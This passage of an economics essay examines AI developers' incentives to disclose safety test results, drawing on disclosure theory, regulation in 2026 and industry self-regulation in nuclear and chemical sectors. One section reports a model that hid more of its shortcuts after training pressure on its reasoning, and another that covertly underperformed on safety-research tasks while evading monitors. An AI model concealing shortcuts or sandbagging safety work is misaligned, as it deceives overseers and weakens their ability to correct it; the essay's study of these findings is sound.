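Weak penalties for hiding results can also backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes Dye's 2017 finding that higher damages for concealment can lead to less disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation if they are misled will pay more for a product the seller has said nothing about.

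The earlier uniform model, in which a firm has a result with probability p and hides any result below t, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose now that a customer who overpaid because of a hidden result can expect to recover a share d of the overpayment, after allowing for the chance that nobody discovers it. The threshold then satisfies

p(1 − d)t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0.

If 90 per cent of firms have results, they hide those below 0.24 when there are no damages, below 0.30 when d (expected damages as a share of the overpayment) is 0.5, and below 0.42 when d is 0.9. Once d exceeds 1, hiding a result loses money, so every firm with a result discloses it. The damages awarded therefore have to exceed the overpayment by enough to make up for undetected cases.

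Even penalties that high bring back the problem that Matthews and Postlewaite identified. Customers now know that silent firms have no results, so customers pay those firms 0.5, and testing no longer raises a firm's expected revenue. Penalties are also hard to set when investigators cannot tell concealment from ignorance. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (Barreto, Reinert and colleagues, 2023) cites a model by Laube and Böhme of laws that require firms to report security breaches. Audits cannot always show whether a firm knew about a breach, so it may be difficult to impose penalties large enough for the law to benefit society.

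### Compulsory sharing between rivals

A duty to share results with competitors can also make the results worse. Barreto and colleagues model two insurers that sell cover against cyberattacks and face the same uncertain cost of claims. Each decides how much to spend on improving its data. If the law makes them share, each can still hand over its data without improving it first. In some cases, the duty reduces the number of insurers that invest from two to one or none.

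An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose testing for a shared hazard costs 3 and knowing the result is worth 4 to each firm. If firms keep results to themselves, both test and each gains 1. If they must share, one firm can get the other's result for free, so only one tests.

That isn't necessarily bad. In this example, the firms' combined gain rises from 2 to 5 because the second test was a duplicate. Compulsory sharing does harm when the second test would have caught something the first missed, or when each firm waits for the other to test. Safety tests are rarely exact duplicates, since different testers try different attacks.

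Compulsory reports can also be of poor quality. Barreto and colleagues describe a study of the incident reports that Swedish firms had to file in 2020 under European security rules. The study found the economic information incomplete and sometimes hard to interpret. Insurance Europe, an industry association, has asked that insurers that share data receive data of equal quantity and quality in return. This would be reciprocal sharing with a requirement on quality that a simple duty to disclose lacks.

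The effect of a rule also depends on which firm must follow it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for medical use. A minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and a firm that adds x units of safety pays x². Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 units, so the product's safety is 1 and each firm earns 0.75. Suppose the government then requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.8. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must still bring the product up to 0.8. The developer's profit then rises to 0.8, the specialist's falls to 0.16, and the product's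 safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

Strong standards for both firms have the opposite effect. If the developer must add at least 1 unit of safety and the finished product must reach 2, safety doubles and each firm earns 1. Neither firm would make the extra effort alone, because it would pay the whole cost and receive half the revenue.

Laufer and colleagues' result suggests that if only the companies that adapt chatbots had to test them and publish the results, the original developers might leave more of the testing to those companies. It does not show that a disclosure duty would backfire, because the study is about safety effort rather than disclosure.

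### Requiring the test as well as the result

A duty to test and disclose closes the gap that Matthews and Postlewaite identified, because a developer can no longer avoid publishing a bad result by not testing. In the example with five safety levels, silence would be an offence, and customers would learn every developer's level. Developers would also have a stronger reason to improve their products before the test. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could regulate testing perfectly, it should also require disclosure.

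To regulate perfectly, a regulator would need to know which tests are worth their cost. In the second example, the information from a test is worth 0.225 to society, which justifies a test that costs 0.2 but not one that costs 1. If every firm had to test, average welfare would fall from 0.15 to −0.225. A regulator that cannot observe these costs may require far too much testing or far too little.

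Rules also tend to specify tests for known dangers. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but need not test them with a heavier one or check how long the brake cables last. A government could similarly require developers to run a standard set of dangerous requests and publish the failure rate, but it could not have included the disguised requests before anyone had discovered them.

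Competitors might look for such weaknesses themselves. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) studies firms that test rivals' products to get unsafe ones removed from sale. When a regulator does its own testing, competitors test less, and firms may then comply less with the standard. Having the regulator only check evidence from competitors works best with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high-quality products. This describes the leading AI developers fairly well, but a developer has little reason to report a weakness that its own model shares.

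### The rules in late 2026

Existing rules differ in whether they require testing and in who sees the results.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Testing | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must follow their own published plan for assessing catastrophic risks | The plan, and a summary of the assessments and their results when a model is released |
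| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with effect from January 2027 | Much like California's | Much like California's |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties that began in August 2025 | Signatories must evaluate the most capable models for systemic risks | Summaries, where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks |
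| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Internal controls and outside audits | Nothing required |

California's law comes closest to a duty to test and disclose. A developer must follow its own plan and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the developer writes the plan, so it still has an incentive to remain ignorant by writing a narrower one that leaves it less to report. It can also black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security before publishing the plan. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, but the public cannot see those reports. New York's law takes the same approach but usually gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

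The European code mainly makes developers disclose to a regulator. Signatories send detailed reports on each of their most capable models to the EU's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. This keeps attackers and rivals from learning details, so disclosure does less harm. But customers never see the reports, so the reports cannot set off unraveling among them.

The US federal approach is less open still. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has kept its rulebook for frontier models private, which has annoyed smaller developers. Under the September accord, each company's internal teams and an outside auditor report to a committee of its own board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord contains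 no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or which standards they apply. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility of making its steps law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The accord could still affect disclosure indirectly. If customers believe that signatories do test and audit their models, a signatory's silence looks more suspicious. This effect depends on customers trusting audits whose findings they cannot read.

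Trump also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). In Plambeck and Taylor's model, firms police each other because they can get a rival's product taken off the market, but the accord gives them no such reward.

### Joint bodies and competition law

Developers could also create an outside body themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body is modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokers regulate their own industry. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but The Information's *Google,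 OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to launch the body without it by early 2027.

Such a body could do much of what a law does. It could require members to run the same tests and publish results on the same day, so that nobody has to go first, and it could expel members that withhold results. But it could hurt smaller developers, who might have to either meet standards their largest competitors wrote or do without warnings those competitors receive. Cohere, a smaller developer, has objected to the plan as a cartel.

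Competition law limits what the members could agree on. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty both prohibit agreements between firms that restrict competition. Rivals can still usually exchange technical warnings. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law if properly designed, and distinguished it from sharing prices, output or business plans.

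A private warning about the disguised requests would probably be acceptable on that basis. A full evaluation of an unreleased model is more sensitive, because rivals could learn from it how capable the model is and when it will reach the market. An agreement to delay new models until their safeguards improve would be even riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy, even if the reason is good. Levin and colleagues found more disclosure under a cartel, but competition law rules out that arrangement because the cartel sets both firms' prices.

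These limits also protect safety, because firms that set a standard together may choose a low one. In the earlier example where customers compare two products, both firms would vote for the low standard. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for this kind of collusion with Daimler. The three carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do so.

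A joint body is therefore most useful when all its members gain from safer rivals, as in the example where an accident at one firm frightens customers away from both. If the members profit from a low standard, someone outside the industry has to be able to overrule them. FINRA, for example, needs approval for most of its rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that supervises it.

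## Are firms' safety efforts complements in practice?

A firm that learns its rivals have become safer might work harder on its own safety, as the cooperative view predicts, or relax, as the free-riding argument predicts. Which prediction is right depends largely on how the firms' efforts combine.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer had studied in 1983 to computer systems. Protection can depend on the least effort anyone makes (the weakest link), the most effort anyone makes (the best shot), or everyone's effort added together (total effort). Varian illustrates these with the walls of a city under attack. If the enemy can choose where to climb, the wall's lowest point decides whether the city falls. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. If the wall's overall strength matters, every builder's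 work counts.

### A two-firm example of each case

Suppose two firms can each make one unit of safety effort at a cost of 3. The first unit of protection for the industry is worth 4 to each firm, and a second is worth another 2. In the weakest-link case, the industry gets one unit of protection only if both firms make the effort. In the best-shot case, it gets one unit if either firm does. In the total-effort case, it gets one unit for each firm that makes the effort.

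| How efforts combine | Gain from effort if the rival makes none | Gain from effort if the rival makes it too | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0 − 3 = −3 | 4 − 3 = 1 | Both make the effort, or neither does |
| Best shot | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 − 3 = −3 | Only one makes the effort |
| Total effort | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | Only one makes the effort |

Firms' safety efforts are complements only in the weakest-link case. But a rival's effort doesn't hurt a firm in any of the three cases, so we can't tell which case firms are in just because they want safer rivals.

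The total-effort result depends on the second unit of effort being worth less than the first. Suppose instead that customers come back only when the whole industry looks safe, so the first unit is worth 1 and the second 5. A firm then loses 2 by making the effort alone and gains 2 by adding its effort to its rival's, so the efforts are complements.

A firm that publishes its safety effort in effect moves first, and whether this helps also depends on the case. With weakest-link protection, if firm A makes the effort and proves it, firm B does best to match it. With total effort, using the values in the table, A's announcement gives B a reason to do nothing. A earns 1 if it goes first with high effort, but 4 if it holds back and B makes the effort instead. Varian finds more generally that moving in turn leads to the best equilibrium in the weakest-link case, and to the same or less protection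 than moving simultaneously in the total-effort case. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn under all three rules. Free riding was lowest with the weakest link and highest with the best shot, as the theory predicts.

A single discovery can involve more than one of these cases. Looking for a filter against the disguised requests is close to a best-shot problem, because once one developer finds and shares one, the others can stop looking. Installing the filter is closer to a weakest-link problem, since attackers can move to any chatbot that lacks it. When a rival shares its results, developers could therefore spend less on research but have more reason to install what the rival found.

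### Why shared damage is not enough

Much of the evidence comes from industries where one firm's accident hurt all the others. Firms' safety efforts in these industries can be only very slightly complementary, even though the industries look like weakest-link cases.

Suppose an accident at either of two firms would destroy business worth 100 to each. A careless firm has a 20 per cent chance of an accident and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If its rival is careless, a firm that becomes careful raises the chance that both avoid an accident from 64 to 72 per cent, which is worth 8 to the firm. If its rival is careful, the chance rises from 72 to 81 per cent, which is worth 9. The rival's care therefore adds only 1 to the return on the firm's own care, although the firm gains 8 or 9 from the rival being careful.

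The complementarity almost disappears when accidents are rarer. If a careless firm has a 2 per cent chance of an accident and a careful firm has a 1 per cent chance, care is worth 0.98 to a firm with a careless rival and 0.99 to a firm with a careful one. Such firms have a good reason to give each other repairs, as in the earlier example where accidents frightened all customers, but hardly any reason to change their own effort when a rival changes its own.

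### Nuclear operators

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators concluded that they shared this kind of risk and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), quote the institute's founding chairman as saying that each licensed operator was "a hostage of each other licensee". Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the institute in detail and considers its success surprising.

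GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how the system worked. INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months. It also reviewed incidents and warned other operators about any that could happen at their plants. INPO shared its reports with the industry but not with the public. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could read the plant evaluations but were not supposed to take copies away.

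Private sharing sometimes replaced public disclosure. In February 1990, for example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was preparing a public notice about relief valves with wrongly adjusted nozzles. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry group, warned operators first, so the NRC dropped its notice. The NRC dropped about 12 notices for this reason in two years, while issuing about 90 a year. The General Accounting Office recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had told the industry.

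Plants ran better afterwards. American reactors operated about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal (2010). It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because all the operators belong to it, which leaves no non-members for comparison. Operators also had a reason to follow INPO's advice whatever the others did. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), an INPO executive says that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Advice that prevents shutdowns would therefore pay for itself even if no other plant became safer.

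INPO may have made safety efforts more complementary by encouraging operators to compare themselves with one another. Claims Journal credits INPO's influence to chief executives' involvement and to harsh but private peer reviews. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) describes a shared platform where members can now compare their performance with the whole industry's. An executive who dislikes being near the bottom has more reason to improve a plant when other plants improve. If this is how INPO works, part of the complementarity comes from the institute, and firms without such a body may not have it.

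Nuclear operators were also not close rivals for customers. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), draw on Rees to attribute INPO's success to the small number of companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and the NRC's power to punish operators that ignored the institute. INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

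Companies that compete more directly have found this model harder to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission suggested a similar model for oil companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that the commission argued an industry's reputation depends on its worst performers. But the Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that oil companies would worry about exposing proprietary information, and that joint action raises competition-law concerns that are less serious for regulated utilities. In both respects, AI developers are more like oil companies than utilities.

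Camacho found that only one of nine new nuclear companies in a federal pilot for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. A serious accident would hurt these companies as well, but that shared risk has not been enough to make most of them join. Many have only designs so far, so they cannot yet gain the more reliable operation that benefits established members.

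### Chemical makers

The chemical industry provides better measurements, partly because many firms stayed outside its safety programme. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's main trade association responded in 1989 by requiring all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety, pollution and informing local communities.

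Barnett and King studied how chemical accidents affected the share prices of firms that had not caused them. They followed 735 firms from 1980 to 2000 and used 92 accidents that injured or killed somebody, excluding Bhopal. For each accident, they compared the other firms' share prices over five days with what investors would have expected given the market's movements.

| Period | Loss to other firms in the same line of business after an average accident |
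|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1% |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

For comparison, an average accident over the whole period cost the firm responsible about 1.4 per cent of its share value. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, other firms therefore had nearly as much at stake in an accident as the firm that caused it. The figure for the years before Bhopal is less certain because only 4 per cent of the observations come from those years.

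Once Responsible Care existed, accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry. Barnett and King also tested whether this was because investors had forgotten Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. Members were no better protected than non-members when another firm had an accident, so firms could benefit without joining.

Disclosure may explain part of this. Under Responsible Care, firms were supposed to tell local people about the risks of their plants, and companies held thousands of plant tours. Barnett and King suggest that people who already understand a danger learn less from an accident, and so have less reason to think worse of other firms. If they are right, disclosing risks protects rivals' reputations from the discloser's accidents, but also gives them less reason to care how safe the discloser is.

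Members of the programme improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox found this using data on toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and type. They also found that firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join.

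The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. But King and Lenox found that only non-members cut emissions faster after 1990 than before. Members had to report their own progress each year, but no outside auditor checked the reports, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling behind. King and Lenox also note that a trade association can protect its members' shared reputation by improving public opinion of them without making them cleaner.

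These results count against strong complementarity. If each member's effort had greatly raised the return on the others' effort, a joint promise to improve should have led members to do more. Free riding on a shared reputation explains the pattern better. Emissions are only one kind of harm, though, and investors and the public may pay more attention to accidents. Responsible Care may have done better on accidents. It reduced members' accidents by 69 per cent between 1988 and 2001, according to an estimate that adjusts for which firms chose to join. Even that would show only that the programme worked for its members, not that one member's care led another to take more care.

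A firm's safety problems can hurt even its direct competitors. Barnett and King cite 1985 research which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the firm making the recall. Investors evidently expected the harm to General Motors to outweigh any gain from customers leaving its rivals. AI developers could similarly lose from each other's accidents, even while competing hard for the same customers.

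### What AI developers share

Developers already exchange jailbreaks and safety protocols under the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement. This exchange fits the weakest-link case, but it is less clear that members work harder on safety because the others do. A member could instead use the warnings it receives in place of its own tests.

In 2026 developers also exchanged information about model copying, in which another company uses a model's answers to train a competing product. Each developer gains directly from spotting outsiders who copy its work, so this exchange is better evidence about the developers' common commercial interests than about their safety efforts.

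Attackers can also make firms' safety efforts complements in a way that discourages sharing. If a rival blocks the disguised requests first, attackers may move to the developer's own chatbot. The developer then gains more from installing a filter, but only because its rival's filter has hurt it. It would therefore prefer to fix its own chatbot without sharing the filter. Sharing becomes attractive again if the public blames every developer for an attack on any of them.

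Some developers have nevertheless published findings that made them look bad. In October 2026, Google described a training mistake in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to its written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61 per cent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Rivals that train models in similar ways can learn from the mistake without repeating it, as in the best-shot case.

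OpenAI published a more embarrassing result in November, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as research to make AI more capable, but only about 10 per cent on matched tasks presented as safety research, and it did not disclose that it was doing worse work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company had not found the exact cause. The report gives rivals a reason to test their own models for the same problem, so this disclosure could increase their effort.

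Both findings are difficult to explain if competition always keeps companies from disclosing safety information. But they don't show that the companies published to make their rivals work harder on safety. The companies may have wanted credit from regulators, researchers or customers. Google also published its mistake alongside a reassuring result, that Gemini 4 Argon had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage.

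### Matching a rival's lower standards

If efforts are complements, a careless rival also gives a firm a reason to cut back.

Several developers' safety policies make their own precautions depend partly on what other developers do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* from the same year says that some precautions protect society only if all relevant developers take them, and that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic's 2025 policy left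 it an option similar to OpenAI's, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

This is weakest-link reasoning. If attackers can get the same help from an unprotected model, a developer's own safeguards prevent less harm and may no longer seem worthwhile. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the careless developer limits how far it can reduce its safeguards. If two developers both followed that rule, the less protective one could not use it to lower its standards further.

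Such policies also affect what a developer gains from disclosure. If it shows that its safeguards are strong, rivals lose an excuse to weaken theirs. Disclosing a weakness could persuade a rival that expensive precautions are no longer useful. But the policies only describe what developers might do, and a company that wanted to cut its safeguards anyway could cite a competitor as justification.

An experiment with people gives some evidence of actual matching. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants recruited online, who acted as competing technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Players could see each other's choices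 from earlier rounds. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

The player who had gone furthest won 100 experimental units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner who had played unsafely could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

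| Maximum chance of a setback | Share of choices that were unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would play more safely at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups.

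They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the main analysis, the logistic regression coefficient ranged from 0.61 to 0.86, which means that someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis they had planned in advance, at 0.28 (about 57 per cent), and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. That analysis allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, so differences between pairs may explain part of the apparent matching.

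In a single round, choosing unsafe over safe development gained a player 1.4 units, whatever the opponent did. The round payoffs therefore had no complementarity, although an unsafe opponent reduced a player's payoff by 0.4 units. If players really matched each other, the reason must have been the race for the prize or a wish to respond in kind.

People who were behind seemed to take more risks, but the evidence for this was less consistent across the analyses. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment left out the danger that matters most for shared reputations, which is that one firm's setback also hurts its competitors. Since every pair competed under the same rules, Fernández Domingos and Han could not test whether more competition leads to less safety. Their results make downward matching plausible among AI developers but are weak evidence of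 how large it would be.

### What data would settle the question

To test whether developers' safety efforts are complements, researchers would first need to measure them. They could use hours of testing, the computing power used for safety research, or how long a developer delays a model to fix its safeguards. They should count work to find remedies separately from work to install them, because one firm's search may substitute for another's, while firms' installation efforts are complements.

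Developers' efforts can rise together without being complements, because a newly discovered danger can lead every developer to test more even if none responds to the others. To identify complementarity, researchers need something that changes one developer's effort without revealing anything new about its rivals' own products. In the core model, the rival's change in effort divided by the first developer's change then equals q, the measure of complementarity.

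Suppose a new law makes one developer spend another 100 hours testing each model. If a rival that the law doesn't cover then adds 30 hours, q is about 0.3 and the efforts are complements. If the rival cuts its testing by 20 hours, q is about −0.2 and they are substitutes. Researchers could try to measure this using California's law because it applies only to large developers. But smaller developers might also test more because they expect the law to cover them soon, so researchers would have to separate that effect from a response to rivals.

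The Frontier Model Forum could use its exchange to learn whether warnings add to members' own work or replace it. It could record when each member received a warning, when the member fixed the problem, and whether the member then did more or less testing of its own. For warnings that aren't urgent, the Forum could tell members in random order over a few days and compare those that had heard with those that hadn't.

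Researchers would have to measure the externality separately. They could repeat Barnett and King's study with AI incidents, tracking how many customers rivals gain or lose in the following weeks, along with the share prices of publicly traded developers. If rivals usually lose customers after an incident, they have a reason to share repairs even if q is close to zero. If they usually gain customers, a high q could make their efforts rise and fall together without giving any of them a reason to help the others become safer.

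## Do customers notice and reward disclosed safety results?

A developer deciding whether to publish a bad test result has to guess how customers will react to the result and how they will react to silence. The unraveling argument depends on customers treating silence as bad news. Evidence from a laboratory game, restaurants and health plans suggests that they do so only partly. AI adds another difficulty, because much of the harm falls on people who are not the developer's customers.

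### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough of senders who disclosed nothing.

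Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld, so they seem to have stayed silent because they correctly expected it to work. Receivers mostly acted on their stated beliefs, but they were mistaken about what a sender's silence meant.

Receivers made the mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. Someone who plays many rounds and sees the truth after each one could learn what silence usually means. A company that buys access to a chatbot rarely finds out what the developer's unpublished tests showed, so it has few chances to learn.

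Even a minority of trusting customers can keep a market from unraveling. Take the earlier case in which quality is uniform on 0 to 1, every firm has a result and disclosure is free. Suppose a share u of customers ignore silence and would pay a silent firm 0.5, the average for all products. The rest correctly work out that silent firms lie below some threshold t and would pay t/2. If a firm receives the average of what its customers would pay, the threshold satisfies

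t = u/2 + (1 − u)t/2, so t = u/(1 + u).

| Customers who ignore silence | Firms that hide their result | Average worth of a silent firm's product | What a silent firm receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In this example, trusting customers pay silent firms twice what their products are worth on average, whereas they paid the right average price when disclosure costs kept firms quiet. But customers' trust can't explain silence by more than half of the firms, because a firm with an above-average result earns more by proving it even if nobody draws any conclusion from silence.

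### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In January 1998, Los Angeles County inspectors began giving every restaurant a hygiene grade card after its next inspection. Scores of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, scores in the 80s a B, and scores in the 70s a C. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card in the window. Others let restaurants choose whether to display it, at least until the city adopted the rule. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* used this difference to compare compulsory with voluntary display across 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998.

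Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but a restaurant's revenue began to respond to changes in its score only after the cards were introduced.

| Estimated effect of the cards | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | up 4.40 points | up 3.25 points |
| Revenue of A restaurants | up 5.7% | up 3.3% |
| Revenue of B restaurants | up 0.7% | no clear difference from A |
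| Revenue of C restaurants | down 1% | no clear difference from A |

Scores rose nearly as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory. This is consistent with unraveling, but Jin and Leslie don't consider it strong evidence either way, because restaurants in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory and started cleaning up early.

The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with unraveling. Customers did not clearly penalise restaurants for hiding a B or a C where they were allowed to. Jin and Leslie suggest this was because news reports had stressed that display was compulsory, without explaining that many cities had left it to the restaurant. A diner who saw no card could therefore assume that the restaurant had not been inspected yet. Similarly, a developer can hide a bad result when outsiders think it may never have run the test.

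In this study's best-known finding, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory display cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent and voluntary display by 13 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, concluded from hospital data for 1983 to 2009 that this result does not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived, and admissions were already falling from that peak. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

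Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but they agree that the fall in Los Angeles is not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the evidence that diners rewarded good grades still stands, but the evidence that the food became safer is much weaker.

Leniency probably explains part of the rise in scores. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A. If customers start to reward a safety score, whoever awards it comes under pressure too.

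### Health plans and the number of competitors

American health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are insurance plans that restrict which doctors their members can see. Since 1991 they have been able to apply for accreditation from an independent body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which publishes its verdict even when it refuses a plan. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (2005), by Jin, the economist who co-wrote the experiment and the restaurant study, looked at which plans applied.

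By the end of 1998, 36 per cent of plans had done so. These were mostly the larger plans, and they covered 69 per cent of all HMO patients. The application fee was $10,000, and preparing for the inspection cost another $20,000 to $90,000, so models with a disclosure cost would predict that some plans would not disclose.

Jin found that each additional competitor was associated with a 10 per cent lower chance that a plan would apply, whereas the simplest unraveling model also predicts that the number of competitors makes no difference. Counties with more plans were more likely to have at least one applicant, and got their first applicant sooner, but they were less likely to have every plan apply. A plan with few competitors tended weakly to make the same decision as them, but as the number of competitors grew, it increasingly did the opposite.

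Jin's explanation is that plans used accreditation to stand apart from one another. Once some plans in a crowded market are accredited, another plan may do better by going without accreditation and competing for members who don't care about it. But these findings are correlations, and plans that seek accreditation may simply prefer to enter areas with few rivals.

If AI developers behave the same way, a market with many of them would soon have one that advertises its safety results, while several others would still publish nothing. Buyers could not infer from a few developers' detailed reports that the others were about to publish their own.

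Jin also reviews research showing that patients responded to accreditation and overall ratings, but not to the detailed measures behind the ratings. Some large employers required accreditation before signing a contract. Developers' safety reports consist mainly of detailed measures, so a large business customer with its own experts may use them while most other people ignore them.

A firm may also want to avoid the customers that good results would attract. Jung (2010), in *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets*, found that unraveling was an important cause of disclosure by health plans but was incomplete. Jung argues that a plan may hide good results if they would attract people who are expensive to treat. A developer might similarly worry that strong results on medical advice would attract hospitals, where a mistake would cost it the most.

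### When the harm falls on someone else

Customers have a selfish reason to read hygiene grades and information about health plans, because a diner who ignores a grade risks getting ill and a patient who joins a bad plan gets worse care. The disguised requests, however, mostly endanger people other than the customer, and the few customers who are attackers would prefer the product with weaker safeguards.

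The uniform model can show how much this matters. Let quality now mean the harm a product avoids, whoever would have suffered it, and suppose customers will pay only for a share s of that, the part that protects them. If disclosure costs c, a firm at the threshold gets st − c by disclosing and st/2 by staying silent, so

t = 2c/s.

When disclosure costs 0.1, the share of firms that stay silent rises from 20 to 40 per cent if customers bear only half the harm, and nobody discloses if they bear a fifth. This happens even when customers are perfectly sceptical. They correctly infer that a silent firm's product is dangerous, but buy it anyway because the danger is mostly to other people.

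The evidence from restaurants and health plans therefore applies best to failures that hurt the user, such as false medical advice or leaked data. It applies poorly to misuse and large accidents, unless customers have a reason to avoid harm to others. Liability or conscience could give them one, but neither the restaurant nor the health plan study measured how much people will pay to protect strangers.

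### How much AI developers disclose

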